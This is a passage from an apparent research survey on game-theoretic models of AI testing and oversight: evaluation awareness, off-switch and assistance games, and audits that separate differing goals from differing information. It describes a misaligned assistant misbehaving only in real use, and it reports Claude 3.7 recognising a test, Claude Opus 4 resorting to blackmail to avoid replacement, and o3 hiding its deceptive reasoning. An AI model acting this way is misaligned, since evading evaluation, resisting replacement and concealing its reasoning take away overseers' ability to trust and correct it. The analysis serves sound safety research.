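If the assistant recognises 90 per cent of the company's 1,000 tests, the company has in effect run only 100. Clues that an episode is real use are more damaging. If one use in 1,000 is unmistakably real and no test resembles it, a misaligned assistant does best to write insecure code only in those uses. It then passes every test, however many the company runs. Its fault rate is 0 in tests and 0.1 per cent in use, a difference of exactly d.

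The company could fix this only by making sure that anything the assistant might observe in use also occurs in tests. Chen and colleagues proved that a developer who runs enough tests will then catch a misaligned system almost every time, if each observation keeps some minimum probability in every test and the system would rather fail than always behave well in use. Such a system must sometimes misbehave after at least one kind of observation, and that kind of observation will eventually come up in a test.

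"Enough" can be a large number, however. Suppose the system gains 1 by misbehaving in use and loses 1 by behaving well, and the developer rejects it after a single failure. In each episode it gets a clue about whether it is in a test, and the clue is right 90 per cent of the time in use. Its chance of passing depends on how often the clue is right in tests:

| Accuracy of the clue in tests | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
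|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 0.04% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.14% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) extended these models to systems that face several kinds of task, such as writing essays and producing code. A system may behave well on one kind of task to preserve its chance to misbehave on another. Finding the best policy in such problems is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on testing problems with more than about 100,000 positions. Methods that improve a policy step by step handled one with 4 million positions in as little as seven minutes, but they can stop at a policy that is not the best.

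A developer who calculates only a system's best policy may wrongly expect the system to follow it, even in Tewolde and colleagues' simplest example. In that example, a developer runs up to two tests. Before each one, there is a 1/5 chance that the developer skips testing and releases the system immediately. The system gets 10 for misbehaving in use, 1 for behaving well in use and 0 for failing a test. Its best policy is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 2.43. Always misbehaving has an average payoff of only 2, but it is still better than any policy close to it. A system whose policy changed in small steps could therefore end up with either one.

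### Signs of evaluation awareness

Kovařík and colleagues distinguish an AI system's general knowledge of its training and testing from its ability to tell that a particular episode is a test. In 2025 they described models' scores on benchmarks of such knowledge as non-trivial but not particularly impressive, and expected the scores to improve. By then, models in public use had sometimes correctly recognised tests.

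One of their examples is a biology test given to Anthropic's model Claude 3.7. According to the documentation, a high score would prevent the model's release. The model first planned to give some wrong answers. It then wrote that this seemed to be a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted correct answers. Its good behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of what it does when it suspects a test than of what it would have done otherwise.

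Misbehaviour in an unrealistic test also does not reliably predict misbehaviour in use, since the bound applies in both directions. Kovařík and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a later model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail 84 per cent of the time when it believed another model was about to replace it. The rate in use could be far lower if such situations are rare or look different to the model.

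Researchers who look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test may miss some of them. According to Kovařík and colleagues, when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs but kept the undesirable behaviour.

### Simulating a player before the game

Testing is one way to predict what another player will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which one player can pay to run a copy of the other and learn its action in advance. They assume that the copy either doesn't know it is in a simulation or can't react to being in one.

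In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to cheat, she loses everything and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she expects the company to cheat, so she keeps her money.

Now suppose she can simulate the AI for $7,000. In one equilibrium, she does so five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company without checking, and the company cheats 7 per cent of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. If the price of simulation falls to $1,000, she still checks five times out of six, but the company cheats only 1 per cent of the time. Her rate of checking doesn't change because it has to keep the company indifferent between honesty and cheating, and the company's payoffs don't depend on what she pays. (Walking away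 without checking is also an equilibrium at either price.)

In zero-sum games, simulation benefits only the player who runs it. It can harm both players when their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

Simulating an AI may also reveal less than its next action. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) considered an AI that uses randomness nobody can predict, so a simulation reveals only the probabilities of its actions. In their version of the investment game, Alice decides whether to invest with an AI owned by Bob. If the AI is honest, each player earns $20,000. If it cheats, Bob gets $100,000 of Alice's money. Alice is willing to invest as long as the AI is honest at least 83.3 per cent of the time, so Bob has no reason to make it more honest than that. But at that rate Alice only breaks even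 on the investment, so she can't recover the cost of simulating. She therefore doesn't simulate, and because Bob's AI would then cheat, she doesn't invest.

A less risky option can restore cooperation. Suppose Alice can also make an investment that earns her and Bob $10,000 each if the AI is honest and costs her only $25,000 if it cheats. She prefers the full investment only if the AI is honest more than about 88 per cent of the time. To attract the full investment when simulation is cheap, Bob has to offer an AI honest enough that Alice still profits after paying to simulate it.

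### Auditing a player who may know more

An auditor may also want to know whether a player is using information it shouldn't have. In *Strategic Testing in Games*, Korakitis and Tzamos (2026) use the example of chess champion Magnus Carlsen's 2022 accusation that Hans Niemann had cheated. They propose a rule for checking a player against a known honest strategy. The auditor first decides how often it is willing to accuse an honest player. Within that limit, the rule keeps the winnings it accepts close to what an honest player would expect.

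Korakitis and Tzamos argue that an auditor who looks only at the distribution of play can miss deviations that matter or exaggerate ones that don't. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, the first wins if they match, and the second chooses by tossing a fair coin. If the first player secretly sees the coin and copies it, they choose heads half the time, as an honest player would, but win every round. A first player who doesn't see the coin and chooses heads 60 per cent of the time looks suspicious but still wins only half the rounds. *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, a 2023 paper, describes a test that counts how often a player takes each action, and suggests using it to detect bots and computer assistance. Such counts alone would not reveal the player who copies the coin.

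An auditor who counts wins instead can catch that player, given enough rounds. Suppose the player sees the coin in only a quarter of rounds, and so wins 62.5 per cent of all rounds. An auditor who accepts a 2 per cent risk of accusing an honest player catches this one about 18 per cent of the time after 20 rounds and 94 per cent after 200. In chess, auditors have compared players' moves with a computer's top choices. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) lists problems with relying on this comparison alone, including choosing which games to examine and testing so many players that some look suspicious by chance.

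A company that monitors its coding assistant after release faces similar difficulties. Suppose it finds no faults in 1,000 tests and 10 in 10,000 uses. This is only weak evidence that the assistant behaves differently in use. If the fault rate were the same in both settings and there were 10 faults across all 11,000 episodes, all 10 would fall in use about 39 per cent of the time.

### Objections to the strategic view

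Kovařík and colleagues dismiss as speculation the objection that developers will always be able to make tests realistic enough, and say researchers should develop and check the methods this would require. More capable AI will help people build realistic tests, but will also be better at recognising them, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster. In the coding example, the tests would have to cover even the one use in 1,000 that is unmistakably real.

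Developers might instead detect deception by examining a system's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues think such methods may be harder to fool than ordinary benchmarks, but note that an advanced system could also learn to make them less informative.

A system can behave differently in tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all others. Some people think developers can wait for better evidence because current models may not be strategic, but Kovařík and colleagues point out that strategic deception might go unnoticed when it first occurs, and that solutions could take time to develop. Even if a system's policy takes no account of tests, the total variation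 bound still applies, and the system may fail on observations that the tests left out.

The opposite worry is that testing will stop working for very capable systems and meanwhile gives false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this far from conclusive, but they warn against concluding from their own model that a company can reduce harm as far as it likes by running more tests. More tests can do this only if the system can never be sure it is in use and the company recognises every fault.

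## Oversight by people who know less than the system

The tests in the last section had to catch systems whose goals might differ from the developer's. Suppose instead that an AI system has exactly the same goals as its overseer but has information that she lacks. It will do what she would do if she had that information. She may not know what that would be, so she can't simply treat the system as a copy of herself.

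*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) classifies such a pair as a decentralised decision problem rather than a single-agent one. A single agent can base its choices on one belief that sums up everything it has observed, but each player in the pair holds only part of the information. The best plan for the pair may therefore give them different policies.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI would let a human switch it off. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off. The human and the robot both get the value of the action if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The human knows this value, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value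 is.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is 90 per cent likely to be worth 5 and 10 per cent likely to be worth -10. It expects 3.5 if it acts and 0 if it switches itself off. If it defers, a rational human blocks the action only when it is harmful, so the robot expects 4.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

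The robot gains 1 by deferring in this example, so it would stop asking if each request reduced its payoff by more than 1. It would also stop if the human made the wrong choice more than about 18 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

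### When the AI also has private information

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In this version, chance first picks a state of the world, and the human and the AI each receive a private observation of it. The AI then acts, switches itself off or defers, and the human decides only if the AI defers. The human and the AI still have the same payoffs, and both know the rules and the probabilities.

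In their main example, an AI writes code to delete files on a user's computer. The operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. If the code doesn't run, both get 0. If it runs, each gets:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
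| Version 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

If the AI always defers, a user with version 1.0 would lose 1 on average by approving, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 would gain 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff is (5 - 1)/4, or 1.

The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The user makes the same choices as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it earns 3. The average payoff rises to 7/4, the most they can achieve without talking to each other. So even an AI that shares a rational user's payoffs sometimes takes the decision away from her.

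They could avoid this if the AI could tell the user which code it had written. She would then approve exactly when the code suited her computer, and the average would be 2. If she instead told the AI her version, it could make every decision itself and the average would also be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if either player can communicate everything it has observed, the pair loses nothing by letting the other decide. The same is true if one player's observation adds nothing to what the other already knows about the state, as in the original off-switch game.

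### More information can mean less deference

As in the earlier games between players with the same interests, more information never lowers the best payoff the pair can achieve. It might also seem that a better-informed human should get more of the decisions. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen. In a second version of the file example, there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

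| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | -5 |
| Version 1.1 | -2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, she approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise. The AI always defers, and the average payoff is 1.

If she can see the whole number, she approves on 1.1 as well. Deferring on type A code then changes the outcome only on version 1.0, where the code doesn't run and a gain of 1 is lost. The AI therefore runs type A without asking and defers only on type B. The average rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI had kept deferring every time.

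Making the AI less informed can also reduce deference. The longer 2024 version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* describes an assistant that fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. Its repairs always help a novice, but they help an expert only if there are many bugs. An assistant that can tell "few", "some" and "many" bugs apart defers unless there are many, and the average payoff is 11/6. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it makes the repairs without deferring in both cases, and the average falls to 5/3.

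Communication has similarly mixed effects. In another example, the human can send the AI one of two messages before it chooses. Without this channel, the AI defers in fewer situations, and the average payoff falls from 1.3 to 1. The AI switches itself off more often rather than acting alone, because the human might approve an action that would give them a payoff of -30. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the AI send more messages can make it defer less if it still can't communicate everything it knows.

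These results assume that the human understands what a request for permission implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores this and decides only from her own observation. More information can then lower the pair's payoff. In this example, she faces one of three situations and the AI sees one of two clues, all equally likely:

| | Clue A | Clue B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 1 |
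| Situation 2 | 2 | -3 |
| Situation 3 | -4 | -4 |

If she can recognise only situation 3, she approves in the other two, where the average payoff is 1/4. The AI defers on clue A and switches itself off on clue B, so the pair averages 1/2. If she can tell all three situations apart, she refuses in situation 2 because its average payoff is negative, and the pair averages only 1/3. A human who realised that the AI defers only on clue A would approve in situation 2 and keep the average at 1/2. If she doesn't realise this, the AI could help her by giving her less information.

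### Assistance games since 2024

Two lines of work in 2024 had already found problems when people can't see everything an AI does. Garber and colleagues report that Lang and colleagues found that systems trained on human ratings can learn to present work with hidden flaws as sound. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons and colleagues showed that an assistant may have a reason to tamper with what the human sees, even though it is trying to maximize her payoff.

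Later work moved from single decisions to longer tasks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets an AI choose repeatedly between acting and asking, and includes the off-switch game as a special case. *AssistanceZero* (2025) adapts the game-playing program AlphaZero to assistants that can't see the human's goal, after a standard learning method failed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to each learn a nearly optimal policy. In the last two papers, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the main private information is the human's knowledge of what she wants.

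Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives each side something to hide. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, which the operator can't see, and only she knows how much she cares about accidents and speed. For an operator who minds accidents, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and -840 if it is about to collapse. She thinks a collapse is 30 per cent likely, so she values the retrieval at

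0.7 × 430 - 0.3 × 840 = 49.

Suppose the robot knows that the shelf will collapse. The operator would stop the robot on her own judgement only if she thought a collapse was more than about 34 per cent likely. If the robot asks for permission and she doesn't treat the request as a warning, she will approve. Asking would then cost 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

If both understand that the robot asks only when there is danger, she will stop it. The robot thinks there is an even chance that the operator is someone who would want it to stop, so their expected gain from this convention is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 - 100), or 96. The robot's knowledge and the payoffs are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the operator knows what a request means.

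She can learn this from repeated encounters, but if the shelf is unsound, she will probably learn of the danger from the first accident. Each retrieval from an unsound shelf has a 90 per cent chance of causing an accident that could not happen with a sound one. Tong also considers an operator who takes account of a request only from the next round on. The first retrieval still goes ahead, but after a single request she no longer has to learn from accidents.

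### An adviser that cannot credibly stay silent

An AI that helps one person may also affect how others treat that person. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that advises a defender who faces an attacker. For instance, someone who wants to upset a coworker can ask a chatbot how to prepare for a coworker who tries to upset them.

Their main theorem concerns zero-sum games that are too hard for the players to solve unaided. It assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. If the AI's advice is public and always lets the defender work out her best strategy, the attacker can always work out his own. In almost all zero-sum games, once he knows her best strategy, he can find his by solving a system of linear equations.

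Selective disclosure sometimes helps when the players lack information rather than computing power. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' zero-sum examples, always revealing the state publicly leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2, but revealing it only in the two states where this helps her raises that average to 3/4.

In games that aren't zero-sum, the AI's presence can harm the defender even though it is trying to help. Suppose the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI knows which and can publicly prove it, but the attacker doesn't know. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell:

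| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, -2 | -10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so he chooses the minor attack. The defender then gets 2.

With the AI, things go wrong in three steps:

1. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, because the attacker will then leave her alone and she will get 3 instead of 2.
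2. The attacker knows this, so he takes silence as a sign that she is weak and launches a major attack.
3. If she is weak, the AI can't help her, because both silence and disclosure lead to a major attack.

The defender now averages (3 - 10)/2, or -3.5. The AI would do better by staying silent in both states, but the attacker won't believe it will, because a strong defender always gains from disclosure.

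Private advice can also backfire. In another example, a defender can guess which of two states has occurred or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses between two actions:

| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | -10, 0 | -10, 0 |

Without advice, the defender doesn't guess, the attacker chooses R, and she gets 3. If the AI tells her the state, she guesses correctly. The attacker expects this and chooses L, so she gets only 2. If the attacker hadn't known about the AI, she would have got 4. The advice hurts her because the attacker knows she has it, just as openly watching an opponent's move can hurt a player.

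Mattsson and colleagues propose that the AI commit in advance to telling nobody anything, which restores the payoffs of 2 and 3. In the first example, a less strict commitment would be even better for the defender. If the AI promised to prove her strength in just under two thirds of the cases where she is strong, silence would still leave the attacker unsure enough to prefer a minor attack, and she would average about 2.33. The attacker has to be able to trust the promise, because the AI has an incentive to break it whenever the defender is strong.

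### Telling different information from different goals

An overseer who sees an AI act without permission may suspect that it has different goals. In the first file-deletion example, the overseer can sometimes tell whether it does by comparing what the AI knew with what happened.

Suppose the AI runs legacy code on version 2.0 without asking, and the code fails. A user who knew both the version and the type of code would have refused. But an AI that shares her payoffs and can't see the version will run legacy code on version 2.0 in a quarter of all cases, so one such failure is no evidence that the AI's goals differ from hers.

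A crash caused by modern code is different because the user, if asked, would have refused on version 1.0 and approved on version 2.0. Asking therefore gives the same payoff as running modern code without asking if the version is 2.0, and a payoff 5 higher if it is 1.0. An AI with the same payoffs would run modern code without asking only if it was certain that the version was 2.0.

A longer record can reveal more. Let x be the share of unrequested legacy runs that are on version 1.0. Their average payoff is 3x - (1 - x), or 4x - 1, so an AI with the user's goals would rather switch itself off if x were below 1/4. This is true whatever private clues the AI has about the version, as long as it interprets them correctly. An AI that could secretly see the version and wanted the code to fail would run legacy code only on version 2.0, so x would be zero.

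An AI that simply likes running legacy code would pass this test, because x would be about 1/2, the same as for an AI with the user's goals. To separate the two, the overseer has to change what the AI knows while keeping the payoffs fixed. If she tells it that the version is 2.0, an AI that shares her goals will stop running legacy code, and one that likes running it will continue. However, an AI with other goals might recognise the test and behave well until it ends.

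Counting the AI's requests for permission would mislead her here. An AI that shares her goals and knows her version no longer needs to ask about anything, so it may defer less after she informs it, even though its decisions have improved.

To apply these tests, the overseer needs a record of what the AI observed, what it did and which state had occurred, and she must know how it expected her to respond. Even then, a failed test is evidence of different goals only if the AI chooses best replies and has accurate beliefs. For example, an AI that was wrongly certain of version 2.0 could crash the computer while trying to help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes that the human and the robot start from the same known probabilities, but notes that this is unlikely in practice.

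The overseer must also have described her payoffs correctly. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, so an AI that maximizes it may still act against their wishes. Suppose being asked is worth more than 1.5 to the user in the file-deletion example each time it happens. She would then prefer the AI to defer every time. If the payoff table left this out, the AI would keep running legacy code without asking, and it would pass every test based on that table.
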